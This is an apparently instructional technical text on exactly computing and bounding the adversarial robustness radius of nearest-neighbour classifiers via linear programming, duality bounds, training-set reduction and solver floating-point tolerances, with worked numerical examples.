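For full MNIST, at most 785 of the roughly 60,000 constraints bind at a non-degenerate optimum. In 100 of their ℓ2 programs for MNIST, Wang and colleagues found that on average only about 50 of some 7,600 constraints influenced the solution. These constraints depend on both z and xⱼ, so we cannot list them before seeing the test input. The methods in the next section look for them separately for each input.

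### Reducing images to 25 features

Yang and colleagues kept their problems small enough for the plain method. They used nine datasets with two labels each:

| Dataset | Training points | Features | Coefficients per full-cell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| fourclass | 662 | 2 | 1,322 |
| halfmoon | 2,000 | 2 | 3,998 |
| diabetes | 568 | 8 | 4,536 |
| cancer | 483 | 10 | 4,820 |
| austr. | 490 | 14 | 6,846 |
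| covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 107,946 |
| Fashion-MNIST 0 versus 6 | 12,000 | 25 | 299,975 |
| Fashion-MNIST 3 versus 5 | 12,000 | 25 | 299,975 |
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 13,007 | 25 | 325,150 |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The experiments ran on a desktop computer with an eight-core Intel i7-9700K processor and 32 GB of memory, using the commercial solver Gurobi. They computed radii for 100 correctly classified test inputs per dataset, which means about 650,000 programs on MNIST 1 versus 7. One of the defences tested required an attack on every training point. This would have meant about 85 million programs, so the experiments used an approximate attack for this defence on the large datasets.

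The three image datasets have 25 features because the researchers first applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. An image's positions along the first 25 of these directions are its new features.

They give two reasons for this step, and add efficiency as a third in an appendix. First, nearest-neighbour and similar classifiers are normally used on low-dimensional data. Second, their defence, which removes training points until differently labelled points are far enough apart, needs non-binary features. If every feature is 0 or 1, any two different points are at ℓ∞ distance exactly 1, so the distance cannot separate close pairs from distant ones.

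PCA changes what the radius means. The classifier now compares images by 25 PCA features, so its nearest training image may differ from the one found by comparing all pixels. The radius also measures changes to those features rather than to pixels. A radius of 0.1 means that the label can change without any PCA feature changing by more than 0.1, but it does not mean that some pixel has to change by 0.1.

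For ℓ∞ perturbations, a radius in PCA features can be much larger than the pixel radius it guarantees. Each PCA feature is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the weights are all equally large, each is 1/28 in absolute value. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight then changes the feature by 784 × 0.01/28 = 0.28. In the worst case, a radius of 0.1 in PCA features guarantees the label only for pixel changes below about 0.0036. Rescaling the features to between 0 and 1, as Yang and colleagues did, changes this factor of 28.

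For ℓ2 perturbations, the guarantee carries over to pixels if the PCA features are not rescaled. Projecting a perturbation onto 25 perpendicular directions can't make it longer, so a pixel perturbation shorter than the radius computed on the PCA features cannot change the label. The pixel radius may be larger, because the smallest change to the PCA features that changes the label may require pixel values outside the valid range.

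A linear program can also compute the exact pixel radius of a classifier that uses PCA. The 25 features are linear functions of the pixels, so the distance constraints remain linear in the pixel changes. The program has a variable for each pixel change and each feature change, and 25 equations connecting them. The objective and the box constraints apply to the pixels. Each distance constraint still has only 25 coefficients, which preserves much of the memory saving, but the program again has more than 784 variables.

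## Bounds that make most of the programs unnecessary

The plain method solves a program for every point with a different label, although only the smallest optimal value matters. A lower bound on that value is quick to compute and often rules a program out without solving it. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues used such bounds to cut the number of programs solved per test image from about 54,000 to between two and three, while keeping the result exact.

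### The distance to a single bisector

Take one other-label point xⱼ and one point xᵢ with the predicted label. The perturbation has to satisfy

2(xⱼ − xᵢ)·δ ≥ ‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖².

Suppose that no feature may change by more than r. The left-hand side is then largest when every feature moves by the full r in the direction from xᵢ to xⱼ. Each feature contributes r times the absolute difference between the two points, so the left-hand side is at most 2r‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. To reach the required amount, r must be at least

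(‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁).

This is the one-bisector bound. Without box constraints, it is the exact ℓ∞ distance from z to the bisector of the two points, and computing it takes only a few sums and no solver. If z is already on xⱼ's side of the bisector, the formula gives a negative value and the bound is zero.

The ℓ1 norm appears in the denominator because it is the dual norm of ℓ∞. The dual norm of a vector v is the largest value that v·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. In the worked example, the vector v from a₁ to b₁ is (0.6, 0.3). With ℓ∞ perturbations, the best δ is (1, 1), which gives 0.9, the sum of the entries. With ℓ1 perturbations, the best δ is (1, 0), which gives 0.6, the largest entry. With ℓ2 perturbations, the best δ points along v and gives its Euclidean length, 0.67. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Voráček and Hein derive the bound for all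 three norms this way, and their argument works for any other norm with its dual norm in the denominator.

To move into the region of xⱼ, the perturbation has to cross the bisectors with all the predicted-label points, so the largest of the bounds for xⱼ applies. The attacker can choose any xⱼ, so the smallest of these values bounds the radius:

ε* ≥ minⱼ maxᵢ (‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁).

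The first section used a cruder bound for ℓ2 perturbations, half the gap between the distance to the nearest other-label point and the distance to the nearest predicted-label point. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) presents this margin as a robustness certificate for nearest-prototype classifiers, which apply the 1-NN rule to a small set of learned points instead of the whole training set. It has the advantage of needing little more than the triangle inequality, so it also works for distances that have no flat bisectors. But for Euclidean distance it can be very loose. Factoring the difference of squares shows that the one-bisector bound for a pair equals half the gap multiplied by

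(‖z − xⱼ‖ + ‖z − xᵢ‖) / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖.

This factor is never below 1, and it is large when z is much farther from both points than they are from each other. For an MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein measured a mean bound of 0.39 from the gap and 1.86 from the bisectors, compared with an exact mean of 1.99.

### When the bound is already exact

In the worked example, the one-bisector bounds for ℓ∞ are:

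| | Against a₁ | Against a₂ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.39/1.8 = 0.2167 | 0.15/1.8 = 0.0833 | 0.2167 |
| b₂ | 0.40/2.0 = 0.20 | 0.16/0.8 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The smaller of the two values in the last column, 0.20, is a lower bound on the radius, and we can show that it is exact without solving a program. The smallest perturbation that reaches the bisector of a₁ and b₂ is (0.2, 0.2), which leads to (0.4, 0.5). There b₂ is at least as close as either A point, so the label changes. The size of this perturbation, 0.20, is therefore also an upper bound on the radius.

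Voráček and Hein state this check as a general lemma. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the pair that produces the overall bound, and move z to the closest point on their bisector. If no predicted-label point is closer to that point than xⱼ is, the bound equals ε*. The proof is the same as for the example. The check takes one distance calculation for each predicted-label point.

Two pairs tie in the example, and the choice between them can affect the check. To reach the bisector of a₂ and b₂, only the first feature has to change, so (0.2, 0) is also a smallest perturbation for that pair. It leads to (0.4, 0.3), which is still much closer to a₁. The check then fails although the bound is the same, so a failed check does not prove that the bound is loose.

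The outcome also depends on the norm:

| Norm | Bound for b₁ | Bound for b₂ | Smaller bound | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| ℓ1 | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| ℓ2 | 0.291 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.283 |

For ℓ2, the closest point on the bisector of a₁ and b₂ is the point from the earlier section that still has label A because a₂ is closer to it than b₂ is. Finding the exact answer therefore requires solving the program for b₂, but not the one for b₁, whose bound of 0.291 is already above 0.283.

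### Combining several bisectors

A one-bisector bound uses one constraint at a time. Linear programming duality gives the best bound that any combination of constraints can prove.

For a given xⱼ, let A be the matrix with one row xⱼ − xᵢ for each predicted-label point, and let c be the list of right-hand sides, each equal to half the difference of squared distances. The constraints are then Aδ ≥ c. Choose a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint, multiply, and add up the results. This gives a single inequality that every permitted δ has to satisfy:

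(Aᵀλ)·δ ≥ c·λ.

Here Aᵀλ is the weighted sum of the rows. By the definition of the dual norm, the left-hand side is at most ‖Aᵀλ‖₁ times the ℓ∞ size of δ. If the weights satisfy ‖Aᵀλ‖₁ ≤ 1, the size of δ must be at least c·λ. Finding the best weights is another linear program, called the dual:

maximise c·λ
subject to λ ≥ 0 and ‖Aᵀλ‖₁ ≤ 1.

By weak duality, any weights that meet the two conditions give a lower bound, even if they are not optimal. The one-bisector bound is the special case in which a single weight is positive and equals 1/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁. By strong duality, the bound from the best weights equals the optimal value of the original program.

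For b₁, the rows are (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3), and c is (0.195, 0.075). The best bound with only one nonzero weight is 0.2167. With λ = (5/6, 5/6), the second entries cancel, so Aᵀλ = (1, 0), which has ℓ1 norm 1, and the proved bound is 5/6 × (0.195 + 0.075) = 0.225. The perturbation (0.225, 0.2) from the earlier section has this size and satisfies both constraints, so 0.225 is the optimal value of the reduced program. The hand calculation there also eliminated δ₂ by adding these two constraints with equal weights.

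Given one set of valid weights for each other-label point, the smallest of the values c·λ is a lower bound on ε*. A reader can check this bound by multiplying and adding, without trusting the solver that found the weights. This also helps guard against rounding error, as the next section explains.

### Sorting and skipping

Duality divides the work between attack and verification. A perturbation that satisfies the constraints for any one xⱼ gives an upper bound on ε*, while a lower bound needs a proof for every xⱼ. The accelerated search therefore looks for a small perturbation early and uses cheap proofs for the rest:

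1. Compute a one-bisector bound for each other-label point.
2. Sort the other-label points so that promising ones come first.
3. Solve the program for the first point and store its optimal value as the best answer so far.
4. For each later point, skip the program if its bound is at least as large as the best answer. Otherwise solve it, and update the best answer if the new value is smaller.

The final answer is exact because the search skips a program only after proving that it cannot improve on the best answer.

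Wang and colleagues sort the points by distance from z, since closer points tend to need smaller perturbations. In the worked example, this puts b₁ first. Its reduced program gives 0.225, which is above the bound of 0.20 for b₂, so the search has to solve both programs. Sorting by the bounds instead puts b₂ first. Its value of 0.20 is below the bound of 0.2167 for b₁, so the search skips b₁. Voráček and Hein also begin with the point that has the smallest bound.

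Sorting the points by their bounds lets the search stop at the first point whose bound reaches the best answer so far, because all later bounds are at least as large. Ties aside, the search then solves only the programs whose bounds are below ε*, which any search relying on these bounds would have to solve.

Computing the bounds also takes time, because full MNIST has about 324 million pairs of one predicted-label point and one other-label point for each test image. Using fewer pairs gives a weaker but still valid bound. Wang and colleagues compare each other-label point with only eight predicted-label points. Voráček and Hein first use only the predicted-label point nearest to z, so they compute at most one bound per other-label point. They prove that even this bound is at least as good as half the distance gap when the classifier's distance and the perturbation norm are the same.

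### Solving a program with few constraints

The programs that remain still have thousands of constraints, most of which have no effect. Wang and colleagues remove some of them in advance. If z is already on xⱼ's side of a bisector, and farther from it than the largest perturbation of interest, no such perturbation can cross back. For ℓ∞ perturbations up to size r, the constraint against xᵢ is unnecessary when

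‖z − xᵢ‖² − ‖z − xⱼ‖² > 2r‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁.

Suppose the worked example had a third A point at (1, 1). Its squared distance from z is 1.13, compared with 0.41 for b₂, and its ℓ1 distance from b₂ is 0.6. The constraint comparing these two points holds for every perturbation smaller than 0.72/1.2 = 0.6. We already know an adversarial perturbation of size 0.225, so the program for b₂ can leave this constraint out.

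A safe initial choice for r is the size of xⱼ − z, the perturbation that moves z onto xⱼ. Setting r to the best answer so far also works and removes more constraints. If the shortened program returns a value below r, every omitted constraint holds at its solution. If it returns r or more, the full program cannot improve on the best answer.

*Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming* (Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2023) removes whole training points by a similar argument. For 1-NN, let ρ be the distance from z to its nearest training point, and suppose the search already has a perturbation of Euclidean length s. Any input within s of z has a training point within ρ + s. A training point farther than ρ + 2s from z is more than ρ + s away from all those inputs, so it can't be the nearest to any of them, and an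 ℓ2 search can ignore it. This filter is much weaker for ℓ∞ perturbations, because a change of size r in all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 28r.

#### Adding constraints on demand

Another option is to begin with very few constraints and add others when a solution violates them. Each round solves the small program and then finds the predicted-label point nearest to the perturbed input, using one nearest-neighbour query instead of thousands of separate checks. If that point is closer than xⱼ, the solution violates its constraint, which is added for the next round. Otherwise no predicted-label point is closer than xⱼ, so the solution satisfies every constraint. It is then optimal for the full program too, because adding constraints cannot improve the optimum.

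For b₁ in the worked example, starting with only the constraint against a₁ gives the perturbation (0.2167, 0.2167). At the resulting input, b₁ and a₁ are both at distance 0.384, but a₂ is closer, at 0.357. Adding the constraint against a₂ gives (0.225, 0.2), where all three are at distance 0.375, and the process stops. The optimal value can only rise each round, so each intermediate value is a lower bound. If b₂ has already given 0.20, b₁ can be abandoned after its first round, because 0.2167 is already larger.

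Contardo and colleagues apply this idea to a harder problem, k-NN with ℓ1 distance, which needs integer variables. They start without most of the points that have the original label and treat many of the points with the desired label as a single group. After each solution, they find its k nearest neighbours in the full training set, add any that are missing, and take the relevant ones out of the group. They repeat this until the solution holds for the full training set, and their lower bounds never decrease along the way.

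#### Greedy coordinate ascent

Wang and colleagues solve the dual instead of the original program. For ℓ2 perturbations, the dual maximises c·λ − ½‖Aᵀλ‖² over all weights λ ≥ 0, and the perturbation is δ = Aᵀλ. At an optimal solution, weights can be positive only for constraints that bind. Only about 50 constraints bind in a typical MNIST program, so starting with all weights at zero and changing one at a time is efficient.

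Each step computes c − Aδ, whose entries are the amounts by which the current δ violates the constraints. It then picks the weight whose change would most improve the objective and sets it to its best value with the others fixed. This moves the perturbed input perpendicularly onto the bisector of the chosen constraint. If an earlier step moved the input too far past a bisector, a later step can move it back, as long as the weight stays nonnegative.

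For b₂ in the worked example, the steps are:

| Step | Bisector used | Perturbed input | Proved ℓ2 lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ and b₂ | (0.354, 0.531) | 0.277 |
| 2 | a₂ and b₂ | (0.400, 0.531) | 0.281 |
| 3 | a₁ and b₂ | (0.386, 0.509) | 0.282 |
| Limit | both | (0.400, 0.500) | 0.283 |

The first step reproduces the one-bisector bound, and each later step improves it. Voráček and Hein also solve the dual and stop as soon as the proved bound exceeds the best answer so far. For b₁, the first step gives a bound of 0.291, which is enough to stop.

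The same procedure can get stuck on the linear dual for ℓ∞. For b₁, the best λ with one nonzero weight is (10/9, 0), which gives a bound of 0.2167. Changing one weight cannot improve this, because raising the second violates ‖Aᵀλ‖₁ ≤ 1 and lowering the first reduces the bound. Changing both weights to (5/6, 5/6) raises the bound to 0.225. Wang and colleagues give their coordinate method only for ℓ2 and leave ℓ∞ and ℓ1 to linear-programming solvers. Sorting, skipping and adding constraints on demand work for all three norms.

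### Box constraints tighten the bounds

The bounds can also account for the valid range of the features. For one bisector and ℓ∞ perturbations, the best move within this range is still to push every feature in the direction from xᵢ to xⱼ, except that a feature stops when it reaches 0 or 1. The bound is the smallest r for which this clipped move reaches the bisector. One can find r in time proportional to d log d by sorting the features by when they stop.

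The earlier box-constraint example had only one red and one blue point, so a single bisector determines the radius. The plain bound therefore equals the radius without the box, 0.22, and the clipped bound equals the radius with the box, 0.25.

The dual can also use box constraints by giving each one a weight. In the same example, the row is (0.8, −0.2), c is 0.22, and the second feature can fall by at most 0.1. A weight of 1.25 on the distance constraint scales the row to (1, −0.25). A weight of 0.25 on the limit δ₂ ≥ −0.1 cancels the second entry and subtracts 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 from the bound. The proved bound is therefore 1.25 × 0.22 − 0.025 = 0.25.

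For their 4,000 MNIST prototypes, Voráček and Hein report that box constraints raised the mean ℓ2 bound from 1.86 to 1.96. The exact mean is 1.99, so the constraints closed about three quarters of the gap. To save time, they compute the plain bounds first and the clipped ones only where the plain bound could still give the minimum. The clipped ℓ∞ bounds for the whole MNIST test set took 131 seconds, or about 13 milliseconds per image. This was fast enough for them to use the bounds as a training objective, moving the prototypes to increase them.

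### How much work remains

Wang and colleagues tested their ℓ2 method on 100 correctly classified MNIST images with all 60,000 training images:

| | Programs solved per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| With sorting | 2.53 | 8.3 s |
| Without sorting | 25.49 | 36.7 s |

The plain method would take an estimated 12.5 days per image. Even without sorting, skipping removes more than 99.9% of the programs. Sorting then cuts the number of programs by a factor of ten, but the time by a factor of only 4.4. If the other work took equally long in both runs, each program took about 1.2 seconds and everything else took about 5 seconds, so with sorting, the programs no longer took up most of the time.

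The coordinate method also saved time, running more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers (SCS, CVXOPT and ECOS) in a test with a tenth of the training images. In another run, apparently with several test images in parallel, the complete method took 178 seconds for 100 images. Stopping after the program for the nearest other-label point gave a mean upper bound of 1.530, compared with an exact mean of 1.491. Stopping after ten programs matched the exact mean to three decimals. The one-bisector bounds alone gave a mean lower bound of 1.370.

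Voráček and Hein report results for all three norms. They tested their own MNIST model, which has 400 prototypes per digit, and a CIFAR-10 model from earlier work, which has 128 prototypes per class. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Norm | Images settled by the bound alone | Programs per remaining image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,000 prototypes | ℓ1 | 43.8% | 1.86 | 0.54 s |
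| | ℓ2 | 32.6% | 1.77 | 0.49 s |
| | ℓ∞ | 21.3% | 2.75 | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1,280 prototypes | ℓ1 | 75.8% | 1.54 | 0.76 s |
| | ℓ2 | 73.0% | 1.35 | 0.25 s |
| | ℓ∞ | 72.2% | 1.43 | 0.9 s |

The percentages refer to correctly classified test images. The paper labels the fourth column as programs per point, but the totals fit only if that column excludes the images that the bound settled. For MNIST and ℓ2, the total was 11,630 programs, or 1.77 for each of the roughly 6,560 remaining images. The average over all correctly classified MNIST images is about 1.2 programs per image for ℓ2 and 2.2 for ℓ∞, out of a possible 3,600.

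These savings depend on the data. In the worst case, the method still solves one program for every point with a different label. This can happen when many of those points are about equally easy to reach and their bounds are slightly loose.

### Removing training points in advance

The methods so far start afresh for each test input. It is also possible to shrink the training set once, before any test input arrives. Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, calls a training point relevant if removing it would change the label of some possible input. These are the points whose Voronoi cells share a face with the cell of a differently labelled point. Eppstein proves that removing all the other points at once leaves every 1-NN prediction unchanged. The boundary between labels stays where it was, so ε* is the same for every test input and the method remains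 exact. (Identical copies of a point have to be merged first, since neither copy is relevant while the other remains.)

Eppstein's algorithm first connects all training points by a minimum spanning tree, the network of lines with the smallest total length. Wherever a line joins two different labels, both ends are relevant. The algorithm then expands from each relevant point r to others. It inverts all points whose label differs from r's around r, which keeps their directions from r but replaces each distance with its reciprocal. The corners of the convex hull of r and the inverted points correspond to further relevant points. *Improved Search of Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (Flores-Velazco, 2022) shows that the spanning tree is unnecessary, because the expansion finds every relevant point from any starting point. For a fixed number of features, this reduces the running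 time from order n² + nk² to order nk², where k is here the number of relevant points.

A set smaller than the relevant points may give the same boundary, but this is rare for real measurements. *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly* (Rohrer and Weber, 2023) proves that the relevant points are the smallest such subset if the data have no special alignments, a condition that data with continuous noise meet with probability 1. With such alignments, finding the smallest subset is NP-complete for two or more features.

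Other common reductions do not preserve exactness. Condensing methods usually select a consistent subset, which predicts the right label for every original training point but may move the decision boundary. An exact radius computed from such a subset is correct for the smaller classifier but may be wrong for the original one. The same is true of a radius computed from learned prototypes.

The exact reduction is most useful with few features. Eppstein informally estimates that, for n smoothly distributed training points with d features, the number of relevant points grows like n^((d−1)/d). Ignoring constant factors, about 245 of 60,000 training points would be relevant with 2 features, 20,000 with 10 and 59,000 with 784. This agrees with Chang's experiments, in which almost all cells of random points in 20 dimensions shared a face, so nearly every point would be relevant.

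Finding the relevant points also takes a lot of computation. When the number of features is not small, Eppstein's algorithm needs on the order of kn linear programs to find k relevant points among n. With 59,000 relevant points among 60,000, that is about 3.5 billion programs, whereas the accelerated search solves roughly 25,000 for 10,000 test images.

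## Why feature scaling matters for the solver's accuracy

The proof that the method returns ε* assumes exact arithmetic, but most solvers work with rounded numbers. Yang and colleagues scaled all features to the range from 0 to 1 before solving their programs. The only reason they give is that their solver, Gurobi, then avoids rounding errors. They do not explain how these errors arise, but solvers ignore small violations of a constraint, so if the features are very small, the whole constraint can be small enough to ignore. If the features are very large, the computer has too few digits to store the constraint accurately.

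### When a solver accepts a constraint

Computers usually store numbers in double precision, with about 16 significant digits, and round the result of each calculation. If a solver required constraints to hold exactly, it would reject correct solutions because of rounding errors. Solvers therefore use a feasibility tolerance, the largest amount by which a solution can violate a constraint and still count as satisfying it.

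Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives an absolute default feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so a constraint a·x ≤ b counts as satisfied when a·x − b is at most 10⁻⁶, whether the numbers in it are in the millions or the millionths. The open-source package HiGHS has a default of 10⁻⁷, according to its *Feasibility and optimality*, and its simplex solvers also use an absolute tolerance.

Some other algorithms in HiGHS use relative tolerances. PDLP, for example, allows a total error that grows with the combined size of all the right-hand sides. According to HiGHS, this can lead to misleading claims of optimality, because constraints that don't affect the solution still raise the allowance if their right-hand sides are large. A 1-NN program has many such constraints, which come from distant training points. If 6,000 right-hand sides have size 10 each, the allowance is about 8 × 10⁻⁵ instead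 of 10⁻⁷. HiGHS rechecks such solutions using only the constraints that bind, and may change the result from "optimal" to "unknown".

Solvers also rescale the constraints internally to bring the coefficients closer to 1, but this doesn't reliably make up for badly scaled data. According to an answer in the Gurobi forum thread *Solution with start values better than bound on "real" solution?*, rescaling changes the tolerance too. If the solver multiplies a constraint by 0.01, a violation of 10⁻⁶ in the scaled version is a violation of 10⁻⁴ in the original. HiGHS also rescales, but its *Numerical considerations* page says that the tolerances apply to the problem as the user supplied it. The same page recommends keeping coefficients, bounds and solutions at about size 1, and features between 0 and 1 roughly meet this recommendation.

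### Very small features

Suppose we multiply every feature in the worked example by 0.001, as if we had recorded metres instead of millimetres. The nearest neighbours stay the same, and the ℓ∞ radius should fall from 0.20 to 0.0002. The coefficients shrink by a factor of 1,000, but the right-hand sides are differences of squared distances, so they shrink by a factor of a million. The program for b₂ becomes:

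| Compared with | Original constraint | After multiplying the features by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.8δ₁ + 1.2δ₂ ≥ 0.40 | 0.0008δ₁ + 0.0012δ₂ ≥ 0.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| a₂ | 0.8δ₁ ≥ 0.16 | 0.0008δ₁ ≥ 0.16 × 10⁻⁶ |
| b₁ | −0.4δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ ≥ 0.01 | −0.0004δ₁ + 0.0006δ₂ ≥ 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the input is unchanged (δ = 0), the left-hand sides are all zero, which violates the constraints by 0.40, 0.16 and 0.01 millionths. These violations are all smaller than Gurobi's default tolerance of one millionth, so the solver can accept δ = 0 and report a radius of zero, which would mean that the input is already on the boundary between the labels. Whether this happens depends on the solver's internal scaling, but the default tolerance allows it.

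HiGHS's default feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁷ rules out δ = 0, because δ = 0 violates the constraint for a₁ by 4 × 10⁻⁷. The tolerance still allows an optimal value of 0.00015, which is 25% below the true value.

### Very large features

The gap between consecutive double-precision numbers grows with their magnitude, from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ near 1 to about 10⁻⁴ near 10¹². In an example from Gurobi's support pages, adding 10⁻⁷ to 10¹⁰ gives exactly 10¹⁰ because the smaller number is lost in rounding.

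Feature scaling affects the version of the program that uses the perturbed input x as its variable. The right-hand sides of its constraints are ½(‖xⱼ‖² − ‖xᵢ‖²). With features near 10⁶, the squared norms are at least about 10¹², so the computer can store them only to about 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times coarser than Gurobi's tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The program's bisectors therefore differ slightly from the real ones. The solver also has to check sums of very large terms to within that tolerance, and Gurobi warns that a tolerance this tight for such large numbers can make the solver reject the true optimum.

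Features can cause this problem even when they vary little. Computers often record times as the number of seconds since 1970, which is now about 1.8 × 10⁹. The squares of such numbers are about 3 × 10¹⁸, where adjacent double-precision numbers are 512 apart. Two events 20 seconds apart have a squared distance of 400, which can vanish if a program computes it from these squares. Subtracting one number, such as the earliest time, from all the times avoids the problem without changing any distance.

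### Features with very different ranges

A single linear program can contain both very large and very small numbers. In a medical dataset, for example, two patients might differ by 0.05 in creatinine, measured in millimoles per litre, and by 100,000 in platelet count per microlitre. The coefficients for these features are 0.1 and 200,000, a ratio of two million. Gurobi recommends keeping all coefficients within a factor of a million of each other. The right-hand side can be around 10¹⁰, where neighbouring double-precision numbers are 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ apart, which is more than the solver's tolerance.

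The same documentation shows the effect on a standard test problem with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables. The test multiplied the coefficients of each variable by a random factor, which amounts to changing the variable's unit. In exact arithmetic, this would not affect the optimal value.

| Largest random factor | Simplex iterations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,022 | Optimal value −4,497.276 |
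| 10³ | 1,476 | Same value |
| 10⁷ | 16,200 | Same value, but a constraint violation of 839,220 in the original units |
| 10⁸ | 488 | "Infeasible or unbounded" |

The last result is wrong, and in a robustness search it could make the reported radius too large. The search skips any point with a different label whose program has no solution, so a false "infeasible" could make it skip the point that gives the smallest perturbation. If no feature is fixed and xⱼ lies in the valid range, the program for xⱼ always has a solution, so "infeasible" can only be a numerical failure.

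### How a violation changes the radius

For a single bisector, the effect of the tolerance is easy to calculate. Write c for the right-hand side of the constraint

2(xⱼ − xᵢ)·δ ≥ c.

The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that satisfies it has size c/(2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁), as the previous section showed. If the solver accepts a violation of τ, it only has to reach c − τ, so the smallest acceptable size falls by

τ / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁).

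For a₁ and b₂ in the original example, ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁ is 1, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ changes the radius by at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. After multiplying the features by 0.001, the change can be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than the radius of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The error relative to the radius is τ/c. Because c depends on squared distances, making all features ten times smaller makes the relative error a hundred times larger.

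If several constraints determine the solution, their errors combine. In the reduced program for b₁, violating both constraints by τ lowers the optimal value by 0.83τ, compared with 0.56τ for the bisector with a₁ alone. The effect can be much larger when two bisectors meet at a very small angle, because shifting either one slightly moves their intersection a long way.

The limits −t ≤ δₖ ≤ t have the same tolerance, so t can be slightly smaller than the largest change it is supposed to measure. For the ℓ1 norm, the errors in the separate limits add up and can reach 784 × 10⁻⁶ for an MNIST image. Calculating the size directly from δ is therefore better than relying on the objective value.

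All of these violations make the reported radius too small. Rounding errors in the right-hand sides can make it too small or too large. The solver's optimality tolerance can make it too large by letting the solver stop slightly before the true minimum.

#### Near-duplicates with different labels

The formula has the distance between two training points in the denominator, so scaling all features to between 0 and 1 is not enough when two differently labelled points are very close together. Suppose a red point is at (0.5, 0.5), a blue point is at (0.500001, 0.5), and z is at (0.2, 0.5). The red point is slightly closer, so 1-NN predicts red. The constraint is approximately

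0.000002δ₁ ≥ 0.0000006,

so the true radius is about 0.30. But δ = 0 violates this constraint by only 0.6 millionths, so the solver can again report zero. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, it can report 0.25.

If the points are closer still, the solver may delete the coefficient. The two points are then identical in the linear program, so they are equally far from every input despite their conflicting labels. By default, HiGHS treats matrix entries below 10⁻⁹ as zero, according to its *List of options*. Gurobi's threshold is 10⁻¹³.

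Near-duplicates with the same label cause a different problem, because their constraints against xⱼ are almost parallel. Gurobi's *Avoid Rounding of Input* explains that exactly parallel constraints are harmless, but almost parallel ones produce tiny coefficients during the calculation and can seriously disrupt it. Merging such points in advance prevents this, though it changes the classifier slightly if the points are not identical.

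### Writing the programs more carefully

Using the perturbation δ as the variable, instead of the perturbed input, keeps the numbers closer to the size of the answer. We can also calculate the right-hand side without subtracting two large squares, because

‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖² = (xⱼ − xᵢ)·(xⱼ + xᵢ − 2z).

For b₂ and a₁, this is (0.4, 0.6)·(0.4, 0.4) = 0.40, as before. The formula subtracts features before multiplying, so a large constant in all the features cancels before it is squared. It also preserves the small difference between near-duplicate points.

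The most useful change is to divide each distance constraint by 2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁. The right-hand side then equals the one-bisector bound, and a violation of τ changes that bound by exactly τ, however close the training points are. The constraint for the near-duplicates becomes δ₁ ≥ 0.3000005, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ no longer matters. (For ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations, the divisor uses the corresponding dual norm.)

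In the example with features multiplied by 0.001, the constraint against a₁ becomes 0.4δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ ≥ 0.0002, and the tolerance is 0.5% of the radius. We can remove most of this error too by multiplying all features by 1,000 and dividing the resulting radius by 1,000. A power of two, such as 1,024, is slightly better because multiplying by it causes no rounding. HiGHS uses powers of two in its scaling options for this reason.

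Solver settings can also help. Gurobi suggests lowering the feasibility tolerance to 10⁻⁹ to diagnose doubtful cases, and HiGHS allows values down to 10⁻¹⁰. Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* describes NumericFocus, which makes the solver calculate more carefully, in part by using numbers with about twice as many digits. This setting can slow the solver down, and the same page advises reformulating the problem where possible.

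A tighter tolerance cannot remove errors that come from double precision. The manual for FICO's Xpress solver gives the possible error in a computed variable as about 4 × K × R/10¹⁶. R is the largest right-hand side, and K is the condition number, which measures how much small changes in the data can alter the solution. With K = 10⁸ and R = 100, the error could be 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is larger than Gurobi's default tolerance.

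The simplest way to check the result is to run the classifier on z + δ, after adding the small step beyond the boundary described earlier. If the label changes, the size of the total perturbation is an upper bound on ε*, however the solver found δ. This test would usually catch a wrong answer of δ = 0 in the examples above, because a tiny step from z would not change the label.

### Lower bounds that survive solver errors

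The dual program from the previous section can show that no smaller perturbation exists, which running the classifier cannot do. Its bound is c·λ, where c is again the list of half-differences of squared distances. The bound holds only if the weights λ are nonnegative and ‖Aᵀλ‖₁ ≤ 1, but a solver returns approximate weights that may slightly violate both conditions.

We can repair them by setting any negative weight to zero and dividing the bound by the norm:

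ε* for this point ≥ c·λ / ‖Aᵀλ‖₁.

This works for any nonnegative weights that give a positive value, including very inaccurate ones. Poor weights make the bound weaker but not wrong.

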